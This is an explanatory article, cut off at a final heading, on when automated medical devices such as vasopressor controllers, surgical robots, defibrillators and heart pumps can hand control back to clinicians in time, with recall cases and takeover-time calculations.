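# When medical AI cannot hand control back: emergency override and the time clinicians need

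## What handing control back means in medicine

Some medical devices treat a patient without waiting for a person to decide. An insulin pump changes its dose according to a glucose reading, and an implanted defibrillator gives a shock when the heart falls into a dangerous rhythm. When hospitals use automatic devices, a nurse or doctor is usually nearby to step in if something goes wrong. This arrangement is commonly called a human in the loop, which means that a person must approve what the machine does or be able to stop it. A handover is the transfer of control from the machine to the person, whichever of them starts it. The person's part, the takeover, consists of noticing, understanding, deciding and acting. Much of the safety case for automatic treatment depends on the takeover, but sometimes a person cannot take over, or cannot do so soon enough.

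Suppose a patient in intensive care has low blood pressure on the night after major abdominal surgery. A pump is delivering norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. A closed-loop controller, a device that measures a body variable and adjusts treatment by itself to keep that variable on target, reads the pressure from a catheter in an artery and resets the pump every few seconds. Then, while the nurse is at another bed, the sensor fails and its last reading stays frozen on the display.

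If the nurse is resuscitating the patient in that other bed and nobody else on the unit is free, the machine cannot return control at all, even if its alarm sounds for ten minutes. If the nurse is free and comes at once, the machine can return control, but too late, because the pump has been running on a false number since the sensor failed. By the time the nurse has worked out that the display is wrong, taken a fresh reading with an arm cuff and changed the rate, the patient's pressure may have been far off target for several minutes.

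Control is handed back too late when the time needed to prevent a harm exceeds the time available. The time available runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to the point after which nobody can prevent the harm. The time needed runs from the same sign until a person's corrective action has taken effect in the patient. With drugs, that effect can take minutes. Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026) report in *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* that blood pressure takes three to five minutes to respond to a change in a norepinephrine infusion. They also report that clinicians who adjust such drugs by hand typically take more than two minutes to respond once the pressure has dropped. Even a nurse who reacts instantly has to wait for the drug to work, so a nurse at the bedside may be unable to prevent the harm, although on paper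 there is a human in the loop.

A better alarm shortens the time a clinician needs to take over, but it doesn't help when the only nurse is doing chest compressions elsewhere or when the device is implanted in someone asleep at home. In those cases the patient depends on the fallback mode, which is what the machine does after a fault or limit ends its normal automatic operation.

### Sense, decide, act

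A closed-loop controller repeats three steps. It senses the patient's state, selects a change in treatment and acts through a pump or other device. The sensor then picks up the body's response, and the cycle starts again.

Blood pressure can be measured with an ordinary arm cuff, but only about once a minute. A finger cuff measures it at every heartbeat without a needle, but it pauses to recalibrate and can lose the signal when the patient shivers or the vessels in the finger constrict. Drugs that raise blood pressure by constricting vessels therefore make this sensor likely to fail when the controller is giving the most drug. A catheter in an artery gives the best signal, though it will still give a wrong reading if its sensor is mounted at the wrong height. Such failures are common enough to plan for. Felippe and colleagues note that in a trial of an early controller, which switched a drug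 on and off according to cuff readings, monitoring failures interrupted automatic control in 7 of 60 patients, mostly because of shivering.

The decision step may be very simple. One published controller sets the infusion rate by the formula

rate = (10 − *e*) × 3 millilitres per hour,

where *e* is the percentage by which the pressure lies above its target, and the rate can never go below 0 or above 60. On target, the pump runs at 30. If the pressure is 10 percent too high the pump stops, and if it is 10 percent too low the pump runs at its maximum. The norepinephrine controllers that researchers have tried in major surgery are more elaborate. They add a term for the error that has built up over time and another for how fast the pressure is changing.

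The whole loop from detection to effect takes two to four minutes with an arm cuff and 10 to 30 seconds with an arterial catheter, according to the same review. The shorter time is hard to reconcile with a drug that needs three to five minutes, and presumably measures when pressure starts to change rather than when the drug takes full effect.

If the sensor freezes at a reading 10 percent below target, the simple formula holds the pump at 60 millilitres per hour for as long as the reading stays frozen, however high the real pressure climbs. A controller that adds up past errors can do worse, because it adds the same false error at every cycle, pushing the dose towards its limit unless the designers have capped the sum. The decision step and the pump both work correctly throughout. Felippe and colleagues accept holding the last value across a very short gap but consider it hazardous across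 a long one, where a stale number makes the loop look stable. If the link between controller and pump breaks, the pump may likewise carry on with its last command.

More sophisticated software may not make up for a poor signal. When the developers of one two-drug controller added a rule that sped up dosing as the pressure fell, the controller's typical deviation from target rose from 9.5 to 13.1 percent. Felippe and colleagues attribute this to noise in the finger-cuff signal, which the new rule amplified.

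### Approving, supervising, and being unable to intervene

"Human in the loop" covers arrangements that protect the patient to very different degrees. *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), sorts devices by how much control the user has. Under direct control, the machine performs a task and then waits for the user to act before it continues. Under supervisory control, it senses, decides and acts on its own while the user watches and can intervene. In the third category, no control, the machine also runs by itself, but the user cannot intervene in time. The chapter calls only this last category "autonomous", though regulators' definitions vary.

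In intensive care, direct control would mean that the controller proposes each new norepinephrine rate and the nurse presses a key to accept it. A frozen sensor could then raise the dose only if the nurse accepted the change. But every correction, even an urgent one, would have to wait for the nurse, and Felippe and colleagues warn that confirmation designs bring back the reaction delays and workload that automation was meant to remove. If the nurse goes to another bed, the pump stays at the last approved rate even if the patient needs a different dose.

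Under supervisory control, the pump keeps adjusting while the nurse is away, and the nurse can override it by stopping, changing or replacing what it is doing. This counts as supervision only if the nurse can intervene in time. If the nurse is twenty metres away rather than two, a fault may cause harm before anyone presses the stop button. RAPS treats controllability as a property of the device, or of single functions within it. This overstates the controllability of bedside equipment, because a controller can go from supervised to uncontrollable when a nurse walks across the room, with no change in the machine.

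Taking the person out of real-time decisions is sometimes safer. The chapter's example is a robot for eye surgery, whose speed and accuracy may exceed what a person can sense and decide in real time. People instead oversee the robot continuously and review its results afterwards, for individual patients or for groups. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a talk by an official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists the corresponding risk that a machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it.

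### Levels of autonomy, and why level 3 depends on handover

Researchers in surgical robotics usually describe the division of work on a scale from 0 to 5, adapted from self-driving cars. The level names below come from *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022). The right-hand column shows who has to detect trouble, as inferred from the paper's account.

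| Level | Name | Who has to detect trouble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The surgeon, who does everything |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The surgeon |
| 2 | Task-level autonomy | The surgeon, who supervises and also resolves it |
| 3 | Supervised autonomy | The machine, which resolves it or requests a handover |
| 4 | High-level autonomy | The machine, with a surgeon still able to receive a handover |
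| 5 | Full autonomy | The machine alone |

The important step is from level 2 to level 3. At level 2, a robot may tie a knot by itself, but the surgeon watches and is responsible for noticing if the thread slips. At level 3, the robot has to detect the unexpected event and either deal with it or send the surgeon a request to take over. By then the surgeon may be attending to something else, since automation is partly meant to free the surgeon's attention.

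A level 3 system is therefore only as safe as its handovers. The machine has to detect the problem early, send a takeover request while the surgeon still has time to respond, and release the instruments without causing injury. The surgeon then has to grasp the situation quickly. Nagy and Haidegger point out that a surgeon's situation awareness (perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next) may decline while the robot works, so the surgeon may be less prepared to take over than if they had been operating all along. They add that needless requests can also be dangerous. Yet they found that studies of automated surgical subtasks rarely tested handover.

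Detection is the weakest point. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a clinical robot slow down, stop or return control when its confidence falls, its sensors conflict, the patient shows discomfort or the task goes beyond its set boundary. These triggers are sensible, but each depends on a signal that something is wrong. A sensor that freezes at a plausible reading may set off none of them if no second sensor contradicts it. The robot then sends no request for the surgeon to take over, and a surgeon who has been told to expect one has less reason to check for problems.

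### Where automation stands in late 2026

Most closed-loop devices in routine use do one narrow job. Agler's examples are insulin pumps that adjust delivery automatically and implanted cardiac devices that detect and correct abnormal heart rhythms. Both work mainly outside hospitals, with no clinician present.

Controllers for blood-pressure drugs have less evidence behind them. Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, found six randomised trials outside childbirth, with 215 patients in all. Automatic control kept patients within their target pressure range for about 34 percentage points more of the time than manual adjustment did, and cut the time spent with low pressure by about 18 points. Those gains are large, but the trials showed no difference in adverse events or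 length of stay in intensive care, and most ran for only two to four hours under controlled conditions. Sensor failures while the nurse is busy elsewhere are rare, so trials with 215 patients are too small to show how often they harm the patient.

In operating theatres, surgeons still control the robots. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes how a surgeon at a console moves both the camera and the instruments of the da Vinci, the best-known system. Most commercial systems remain at level 0, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*. Automation is mainly found in camera work. One of Agler's examples is Moon Surgical's Maestro, whose software tracks a chosen instrument and moves the camera to keep it in view. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan,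 Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robotic assistants. About 70 percent concerned camera guidance, and the tests took place on artificial models, in simulation or on tissue outside the body.

The best-known experiment with a more independent robot comes from Johns Hopkins University. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a system to perform part of a gallbladder removal on pig organs. One layer of the software issues short instructions in words, such as to move the left gripper closer, and a second turns them into motion. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) says the training set held about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. In some of them, the demonstrators deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as after a missed grasp, and then showed it how to recover. On eight gallbladders that were new to it, the robot completed all 17 tasks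 in the clipping and cutting phase every time, without human help. It corrected some of its own mistakes, including one in which the clip applier had closed in on two tubes instead of one. Electronics360 reported that the robot was slower than a surgeon.

Eight successes out of eight are still statistically compatible with a true failure rate of nearly one in three. The organs did not bleed or move with breathing, and the robot did not perform the whole operation. To prepare the specimens for *ImitateCholec*, a dataset covering the same phase divided into the same number of tasks, people first dissected the tissue to expose the duct and the artery, and they excluded about 10 percent of specimens for abnormal anatomy. If the Johns Hopkins team selected its organs in a similar way, the test left out some of the cases in which a robot would most need to call a surgeon. Because nobody had to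 intervene, the experiment did not measure a takeover.

Work on living animals has followed. In two gallbladder removals on live pigs, described in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026), a senior surgeon controlled humanoid robots from a console, as surgeons already do with other surgical robots. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) had software control the robot instead. The software learned from recordings of a surgeon's hand-held instruments, then used two robot arms and an electric cutting tool to remove the appendix from live rabbits. It succeeded in three of four animals, and all four survived the week of observation.

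The surgeon in that study supervised throughout, could take back control at any moment and pressed a key to tell the software which phase the operation had reached. The keypress was necessary because the team's automatic phase detector agreed with the surgeon only 24.6 percent of the time. Level 3 would require the system to detect when a step has gone wrong, which is hard to do if it cannot reliably identify the current step.

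In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit on one arm's joints halted the robot before the software had moved anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. This was a relatively easy takeover because the surgeon was already watching and nothing had been cut. In the other three animals, the software had control for 15 to 34 seconds and ran the cutting current for 3.0 to 4.6 seconds of that time, so a surgeon who saw the current go on in the wrong place would have had less than five seconds to stop it.

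## When control cannot be returned to a clinician

A clinician may be able to take over some functions of a device and not others. A robot that holds a surgical camera can stop at any moment without hurting anyone, but a stapler that has begun to cut through an artery cannot. Whoever designs or judges a device should therefore sort its functions one at a time, by asking five questions about each:

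1. Can a person act before the harm is done?
2. Is a competent person present?
3. Can the action stop midway without causing harm?
4. Can a person do the task by hand, or safely leave it undone?
5. If the machine fails, will it still warn staff and release control?

If every answer is yes, the function is returnable. If the answer to question 1 or 2 is no, the function is not returnable, because nobody can step in soon enough whatever the machine does. If the answer to question 3, 4 or 5 is no, the designer has to ask whether an early warning would let staff work around the problem. If it would, the function is returnable only with warning, and the design has to guarantee that warning. Otherwise, the function is not returnable.

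The answers depend on where and when the device runs, so a reviewer should answer for the worst-staffed hour. A function can fail by acting wrongly or by not acting, and a clinician may have far less time to correct one than the other.

### Harm that outruns any person

An implanted defibrillator can fail in both ways. The device sits under the skin near the collarbone, with a wire running into the heart. It times the intervals between heartbeats and counts those shorter than a limit the patient's doctor sets. With one common setting, it treats the rhythm as dangerous once 30 of the last 40 intervals are shorter than 320 milliseconds (about 188 beats a minute). In ventricular fibrillation, when the heart's lower chambers quiver and stop pumping, an interval may last only 200 milliseconds, so the count takes about six seconds. The device then charges for roughly 5 to 10 seconds, checks that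 the rhythm is still there and delivers a shock. If the rhythm is fast but regular, many devices first try a painless burst of pacing pulses.

If the device fails to shock, the patient loses consciousness within about 10 to 15 seconds and cannot call for help. Without chest compressions, the chance of survival falls by about 7 to 10 percentage points for every minute before a shock, so most of it is gone by the time an ambulance arrives eight minutes later.

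Clinicians have even less time to prevent an unnecessary shock. A fast but less dangerous rhythm from the upper chambers, or electrical noise from a cracked wire, can resemble fibrillation closely enough to trigger the device. The patient may feel nothing unusual until the shock comes, and even a cardiologist at the bedside would have only a few seconds to notice the error. Holding a magnet over most of these devices stops them from delivering shocks. Hospital staff do this when a device keeps misfiring, but by then the patient has usually had at least one shock.

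Since nobody can correct the device's decision in time, safety depends on how the device makes it. Requiring more short intervals between heartbeats before a shock gives a temporary abnormal rhythm more time to end on its own. Raising the count from 18 to 30 delays the shock by about 2.4 seconds in fibrillation. Based on the survival figures above, that delay lowers survival by at most about 0.4 percentage points, which is a small loss if it prevents many unnecessary shocks.

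External defibrillators, the boxes on the walls of stations and offices, do a similar job with a rescuer present. The rescuer sticks two pads to the patient's chest, and the device analyses the heart rhythm and charges if a shock could correct it. A semi-automatic model then gives a spoken warning to stand clear and waits for the rescuer to press a button. A fully automatic model gives the same warning, counts down and delivers the shock itself.

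The diagnosis is equally automatic in both models. In practice, a rescuer who presses the button approves only the moment of the shock, by confirming that nobody is touching the patient. Most bystanders cannot judge whether the treatment is right, because they cannot read a heart rhythm, and many public models do not display one. The rescuer also usually cannot make a public model deliver a shock when its software has found no reason for one.

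Removing the shock button helps when a frightened rescuer would hesitate or fail to find it. But it also removes a safeguard. If a relative takes the patient's hand during the countdown, the rescuer has only a few seconds to pull the relative away. Which model is safer depends on whether rescuers are more likely to delay a needed shock or to let someone touch the patient.

### Nobody competent within reach

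The rescuer at the station can judge whether people are standing clear, but is not competent to judge the rhythm. Question 2 therefore needs a separate answer for each function, even when the same person is beside the machine.

At home at night, the only person who could respond may be the sleeping patient. In March 2026, the maker of the Omnipod 5, a wearable insulin pump, warned customers that torn tubing could let insulin leak inside the device, according to *FDA flags 2 devices after death, injuries reported* in Becker's Hospital Review. With such a leak, the patient may receive less insulin than the controller ordered, and can respond only if an alarm wakes them.

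During transport, a clinician is usually within arm's reach but may not hear an alarm over a helicopter's engine. They may also know little about the heart pump, even if they know the ventilator well. A device that staff can safely supervise in intensive care may therefore go unsupervised on the way to another hospital, even with a clinician present.

Military medicine is also short of staff. Agler describes FDA collaborations with the US Air Force on ventilators that adjust themselves and with the Office of Naval Research on automated critical care. She notes that such ventilators could let each caregiver manage more patients when resources are strained. But the more patients a medic has, the less likely that medic is to be free when someone must take over from a machine. If six casualties each need ten minutes of hands-on care an hour, the medic has no spare time, and every takeover interrupts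 another patient's treatment.

A remote specialist can take over some functions when no clinician on site can. Agler suggests that telesurgery, in which a surgeon controls the robot remotely over a network, could bring specialist care to forward operating bases. The surgeon is available only while the network connection works.

In space, distance also limits what a remote clinician can do. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so at least 2.6 seconds would pass between an event there and the arrival of a doctor's command from Earth. That is soon enough to correct a slow infusion but too late to stop a blade that is cutting in the wrong place. The one-way delay to Mars ranges from about 3 to 22 minutes, so a doctor on Earth could plan treatment for a crew there but could not take over in an emergency. A crew member would need to be competent to take over, but might also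 be the one who needs treatment.

### Actions that cannot stop halfway

A surgical stapler clamps tissue, drives rows of staples through it and cuts between the rows with a blade, so both sides of the cut are sealed. Until firing starts, the surgeon can open the jaws and withdraw. Once the blade has moved, stopping may leave a blood vessel partly cut. The closed jaws may still hold back the bleeding, so it is often better to keep them shut until the team is ready to clamp or sew the vessel. Taking over during firing therefore achieves little, and the surgeon needs the chance to intervene before firing begins.

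Sometimes a problem becomes apparent only after the cut. In March 2026 Intuitive, the maker of the da Vinci robot, told hospitals to stop using one type of staple cartridge. The company had reports of incomplete staple lines on blood vessels after the robot had signalled a completed firing, according to the FDA's *Surgical Stapler Reload Recall*. MedTech Dive reported that one patient died during surgery and four others were seriously injured. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Intuitive Surgical 8 mm SureForm 30 Gray Reloads* (2026) puts the recall in the agency's most serious class and lists the cause as under investigation.

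A surgeon who trusts the stapler's signal has no reason to keep the jaws closed, so the first visible sign of a problem may be blood. If software were running the operation, it might go straight to the next step. A robot that fires staplers by itself would need a way to check the staple line that doesn't rely on the stapler's signal.

Designers can also build in a pause just before the irreversible step. In the gallbladder procedure that the Johns Hopkins robot performed on pig organs, the robot clips a duct and an artery and then cuts between the clips. A surgeon can still correct a badly placed clip but cannot undo the cut, so the pause belongs after the last clip. Waiting for a person's approval does little harm here, because the clipped tissue will normally be no worse off in half a minute.

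A suturing needle is harder to hand over. If a robot stops with a curved needle partly through tissue, breathing may pull the tissue against it. Pulling the needle straight out may tear a hole, so the surgeon who takes over has to move it forwards or backwards along its curve, and needs to see where the tip is and which way the needle curves. The robot should finish the stitch or back the needle out before handing over, if it still can. An immediate stop is safer only if continuing would do more damage than leaving the needle in place.

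### Tasks no hand can do

Some veins in the retina are only about a tenth of a millimetre wide, which is roughly how far a surgeon's hand trembles. A robot can hold a needle inside such a vein for minutes, but few surgeons could do so unaided. Other tasks are too fast for a person. Lasers that reshape the cornea fire hundreds of pulses a second while a camera tracks the eye and software aims each pulse. The surgeon can stop the laser by lifting a foot from a pedal, but cannot aim it by hand.

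In both cases the surgeon can usually stop without serious harm. The robot can withdraw the needle, and the surgeon can often resume the laser treatment later. Being unable to do the task by hand matters much more when the patient cannot survive without it. Clinicians who lack practice may also be unable to do a task by hand, even when it is within human ability.

Stopping the Impella heart pump is dangerous. Doctors use this tiny catheter-mounted pump when the heart is too weak to keep the patient alive. It sits inside the heart and pushes blood into the body's main artery. A bedside console, the Automated Impella Controller, runs the pump. In 2026 its maker, Abiomed, warned that a software fault could make the console restart. According to the FDA's *Heart Pump Controller Correction*, the pump may then stop and take up to 75 seconds to return to its previous level. Staff have no manual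 way to do the pump's work. Replacing the console does not remove the risk, because the replacement can restart too.

The fault appears to be rare. Abiomed (2026) counted 8 complaints in 125,714 cases, or about 1 in 16,000, though complaints probably miss some events. The company could not rule out a link between the fault and one death. The danger depends on how much blood the patient's own heart still pumps and on whether other mechanical support is in place. Staff can rely on that support while the pump restarts, but without it, an alarm only alerts them to the restart and gives them no way to replace the missing blood flow.

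Changing the console can also go wrong. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags blood pump controller issue linked to 3 deaths* describes another fault, in which a console may fail to detect the pump when staff transfer it from a different console, and show no visual alarm. Staff may then think they have restored support when they have not. A third fault, in the console's electronics, is easier to handle because it triggers an alarm. The FDA's *Early Alert* reproduces the alarm message, which includes an instruction to switch to the back-up controller.

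Abiomed initially left the consoles in use while it worked on a software update for the restart fault. On 24 September 2026, the FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) announced that the company was removing Automated Impella Controllers, but the headline did not specify the fault.

### When the machine itself fails

Many handover plans assume that the machine will still be working well enough to hand over control. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall da Vinci Surgical System Model IS5000* (2026) covers 47 da Vinci 5 consoles at risk of a partial failure. Their outdated display firmware could black out both of the surgeon's displays without raising a fault, while the instruments stayed active. The surgeon would notice at once, but bedside staff watching a separate monitor might not realise that the surgeon could no longer see.

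Control can still be returned in that case, even though the warning fails. The surgeon can halt the instruments by taking their head out of the viewer, and an assistant can then use the external monitor to guide the instruments to a safe place. An emergency stop also locks the arms.

Restarting a machine can be dangerous too. Another FDA recall notice concerns the Monarch, a robot that guides a camera tube into the lungs. If its software restarts after staff have selected the patient's right side, the selection resets to the left. An arm may then move the wrong way and touch the patient or the breathing tube.

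The dispute over power loss in the da Vinci 5 concerns a more complete failure. *Citizen Petition* (2026), dated 4 February, asks the FDA to request a Class I recall of all da Vinci 5 systems, issue a public safety warning and send Intuitive a warning letter.

Both sides refer to a letter that Intuitive sent to US customers in December 2024. According to the petitioners, Intuitive wrote that storms, generator tests or faulty wall outlets could repeatedly interrupt the system's power. These interruptions could force a restart, or damage circuit boards so badly that the system would not start until an engineer replaced them. Intuitive recommended unplugging parts of the system every day, resetting circuit breakers or using an external battery unit.

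If the power fails during an operation, the surgeon can lose the picture and control of the instruments while they are inside the patient. The da Vinci 5's insufflator, which keeps the abdomen inflated with carbon dioxide, is in the same tower as the vision system. The petitioners say a total loss of power can therefore let the abdomen deflate, taking away the surgeon's working space. They estimate that a restart takes 2 to 30 minutes, but acknowledge that the data are limited.

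The petitioners' main evidence comes from MAUDE, the FDA's database of reported device problems. A search for power problems and related terms in da Vinci systems found 2,435 reports, 928 of them received since the start of 2025. Only 50 carried the da Vinci 5's clearance number. After reading them, the petitioners judged that at least 17, and possibly as many as 35, involved the power problem. Some reports lack the right clearance number, so the search may have missed cases. These counts cannot give a failure rate, because hospitals don't report every event and the petition does not include the number of da Vinci 5 operations.

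The petitioners quote 15 reports. Eight mention a power outage or another power problem, and the other seven describe shutdowns, lost connections or other faults. The excerpts describe several switches to ordinary keyhole surgery and one transfer to another hospital, but no physical injury, though the petitioners cite an injured gallbladder elsewhere. The reports are good evidence that surgeons sometimes lose the use of the robot during an operation, but weaker evidence that one electrical defect explains all the cases.

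Intuitive denies that its system is defective. Its *Clarification Regarding December 2024 Customer Communication* (2026), published in January, before the petition, attributes the problem to repeated wall-power interruptions at a limited number of hospitals. The company says its letter repeated existing advice and identified no new hazard or malfunction. It also says that the system works as intended on stable power, and that a later software release made the system more robust. It reports no related complaints in more than 36,000 procedures since the latest update.

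That record is encouraging, but it can't rule out a rare fault. A fault as common as the heart-pump restart, at 1 in 16,000, would have about a one in ten chance of producing no complaints in 36,000 operations. Intuitive also doesn't give the complaint rate before the update, so we can't tell how much the software helped.

The two accounts agree that unstable hospital power can interrupt the robot but disagree about who should protect the patient when it does. Intuitive treats stable power as a condition of use, which makes it largely the hospital's responsibility. The petitioners argue that power cuts are foreseeable and that the robot should have redundant power supplies and a battery that lasts long enough to cope with them. They consider the current model's battery inadequate. The petitioners have the stronger case on this point, because a surgeon can't fix the hospital's wiring in the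 middle of an operation. But whether the FDA should recall every system also depends on how often the failure happens and how much harm it causes.

No FDA response to the petition appears to have been reported by early December 2026, although the agency may have posted a reply in its docket that went unnoticed. FDA rules call for a response within 180 days, but it may be only an interim one. In September the agency published draft guidance on what makers of surgical robots should submit before marketing them. The guidance covers system stability, software and control of instrument motion, among other subjects, according to Kelly (2026) in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*. It applies to new submissions and does not settle whether the agency should recall robots already in use.

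A reviewer needs to know whether staff can free the patient after the power fails, whoever is responsible for the supply. The reports in the petition suggest that they sometimes can. After one hospital outage, the system would not restart properly, but staff put the patient-side cart into manual mode, undocked it (detached its arms from the patient) and finished the operation by keyhole surgery. In another operation, an error triggered a restart while a surgeon was removing lymph nodes near large vessels in the chest. The robot gave a brief spoken warning, then the screens went black and the arms froze in place. Staff could not remove the arms, and the surgeon completed the operation once the system was running again.

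A surgeon may still lack control after the system regains power. During one outage, a needle holder was in the patient's abdominal wall. When the system came back, the camera image was upside down and the surgeon could not move the arms. In another case, a surgeon reported that an instrument kept delivering electrical energy for 2 to 3 seconds after the system shut down, even though the surgeon had taken their foot off the pedal. In both cases the surgeon's normal controls stopped working when they were needed, though neither report describes an injury.

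A battery that kept the picture, the arms and the insufflator running for long enough would let the surgeon stop any bleeding and withdraw the instruments. The surgeon would then have warning instead of losing control suddenly, so the table below classifies this function as a handover with warning.

| Function and setting | Deciding answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Camera guidance, with the surgeon watching | Yes to all five | Returnable |
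| Timing of a semi-automatic defibrillator's shock, with a rescuer present | Yes to all five | Returnable |
| Firing a stapler across a blood vessel | No to question 3 | Only with warning, before firing starts |
| Passing a needle through tissue | No to question 3 | Only with warning, before the stitch starts or once the needle is clear |
| Running a heart pump for a patient who depends on it | No to question 4 | Only with warning, and with other support ready |
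| Controlling surgical instruments during a power failure | No to question 5 | Only with warning, and with enough reserve power to withdraw |
| Shock from an implanted defibrillator | No to question 1 | Not returnable |
| Adjusting a ventilator while the only medic is treating someone else | No to question 2 | Not returnable |

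## Working out how much time a takeover has

Whether a person can act before the harm is done is largely a matter of arithmetic. The designer estimates how long each step takes and adds the steps together:

time needed = machine detection + alarm delay + noticing + reaching the patient or controls + understanding + deciding + acting + time for the treatment to work

A takeover is feasible only if this total stays below the time available in nearly every case.

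### Adding up the steps

The example is again the frozen pressure reading in intensive care, this time with a nurse who is free and a few metres away. The drug response time in the last row is Felippe and colleagues' figure for norepinephrine. The other times are fairly generous assumptions.

| Step | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Machine detection | Software flags a reading that has stopped changing | 30 |
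| Alarm delay | Software waits in case the signal comes back | 10 |
| Noticing | The nurse picks out the alarm from others | 15 |
| Reaching | The nurse walks to the bed | 15 |
| Understanding | The nurse takes a fresh reading with an arm cuff | 60 |
| Deciding | The nurse chooses a new infusion rate | 10 |
| Acting | The nurse resets the pump | 10 |
| Treatment effect | The pressure responds to the new rate | 180–300 |

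The total delay is between five and a half and seven and a half minutes. The nurse's own steps take 110 seconds of that, which is the takeover time, measured from the alarm to the first control action. A manufacturer who reports only the takeover time leaves out at least two-thirds of the delay. A nurse who worked twice as fast would save less than a minute.

Nuclear engineers make the same comparison. In 2022, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment*, a method for estimating how often operators fail at an emergency task. The NRC warns analysts not to stop counting the time required when an operator opens a valve. If the task is to cool the reactor, they should count until the reactor is cool, which usually takes much longer than starting to cool it.

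Drugs differ in how long this last step takes. In *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, Sriram, Abar and colleagues (2026) tested a closed-loop controller on anaesthetised pigs. Norepinephrine took 2.25 minutes on average to raise blood pressure by more than 15 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), whereas clevidipine took one minute to lower it by as much. The first dose may also be wrong and need adjusting. The same paper cites a study of intensive care nurses who followed detailed instructions for adjusting norepinephrine every minute or two. Half of them needed more than 32 minutes to reach their goals.

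Some steps can overlap. If the alarm shows what the fault is, the nurse can start thinking about it on the way to the bed. Resuscitation Council UK's *Adult basic life support guidelines* (2025) use overlap to save time in cardiac arrest. Bystanders should now call 999 for anyone unresponsive and check the person's breathing while they wait for an answer, instead of checking it before they call.

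When the surgeon rather than the robot starts the handover, the sum no longer includes machine detection time and alarm delay. It does include the time the surgeon takes to notice the problem without an alarm, which may be longer than both.

### Why averages mislead

In an example from the NRC's guidance, operators typically need 20 minutes for a task and have 30, but both times vary. One crew in 20 needs more than 24 minutes, and sometimes much less than 30 minutes is available. When the NRC let both times vary, it estimated that operators would finish too late about once in 345 attempts. When it treated the available time as fixed at 30 minutes, the estimate was 22 times lower, at about once in 7,700.

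The NRC then changed only the assumed shape of the distribution of time available, keeping its median and 95th percentile (the value that 95 percent of cases stay below). With a shape that makes very short times more common, the operators were late once in 40 attempts. A medical designer faces the same difficulty, because the result depends on how many patients are unusually frail, and the designer may have little data on them.

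Human response times also have a long tail, with most crews finishing close to the median and a few taking far longer. Data from nuclear control rooms suggest a 95th percentile of about 1.6 times the median, but the NRC cautions that times may vary more outside the control room, where people have to travel and find equipment. A nurse crossing a ward is probably closer to that case. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (Jefferson, Coles and colleagues, 2024) gives guidance on estimating both distributions from research data and expert judgement. The method also suits fast events, and the NRC has worked through a confined-space accident in which people have only 60 seconds.

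Lateness is only part of the risk, since a person may also fail to respond or may do the wrong thing:

chance of failure = chance of no correct response + chance of a correct response that comes too late

Suppose 2 percent of alarms get no correct response, and 5 percent of the correct responses come too late. The chance of failure is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or about 7 percent. A unit with 200 handovers a year would have about 14 failures. When the harm is serious, "nearly every case" therefore has to mean much more than 95 percent.

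Clinicians often take the wrong first action even when the correct one is well known. The American Heart Association recommends a shock within two minutes when a hospital patient's heart stops in a rhythm that a shock can correct. Yet in *Epinephrine before defibrillation in patients with shockable in-hospital cardiac arrest*, a study of 34,820 such patients, one in five received the drug epinephrine before the shock. Some of those responses would have seemed fast if only the time to the first action had been measured.

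A designer also cannot assume that people will make up lost time by hurrying. The NRC's method assumes a normal working pace when it calculates lateness, and it counts time pressure as a cause of errors. Staff who rush may therefore finish on time more often but make more mistakes. A second attempt can sometimes correct a failed first one, but the NRC allows analysts to count on it only if the failed step can still be redone, a sign reveals the failure, somebody is responsible for watching for that sign, and enough time remains.

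Adding up the 95th percentile of each step can overestimate or underestimate the 95th percentile for the whole takeover. If eight steps each have a median of 5 seconds and vary independently, with the spread seen in nuclear control rooms, their 95th percentiles add up to 63 seconds. But the 95th percentile for the whole sequence is about 49 seconds, because a person is rarely slow at every step in the same takeover.

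Now suppose each of the eight steps takes 5 seconds, except in the 4 percent of cases where something goes wrong and it takes 60. The 95th percentile of each step is still 5 seconds, so the percentiles add up to 40 seconds. But at least one step is slow in 28 percent of takeovers, and the 95th percentile of the total is 95 seconds. A designer who added the percentiles would have allowed less than half that time.

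Adding the same percentile of each step's time gives exactly that percentile for the whole takeover only if the steps are all slow together. This might nearly happen when one exhausted nurse does every step at four in the morning. Few designers know how strongly the step times are correlated, so it's safer to time whole takeovers from beginning to end.

### An instrument near a blood vessel

Suppose a surgical robot moves an instrument at 10 millimetres per second towards a blood vessel 5 millimetres away. The instrument will reach the vessel in half a second. If the surgeon needs 2.7 seconds to take over, the instrument will travel 27 millimetres first, more than five times the distance to the vessel.

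The highest speed at which the surgeon can still stop it is

maximum speed = distance ÷ time needed,

which gives 5 ÷ 2.7, or about 1.9 millimetres per second. Even this is too fast for a real limit. If 2.7 seconds is the median, half of all takeovers take longer. With the control-room spread, the 95th percentile would be about 4.3 seconds and the speed limit about 1.2 millimetres per second. The robot also needs time to recognise the danger and to brake. If these take half a second together, the limit drops to roughly 1 millimetre per second, a tenth of the original speed.

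### Glucose falling overnight

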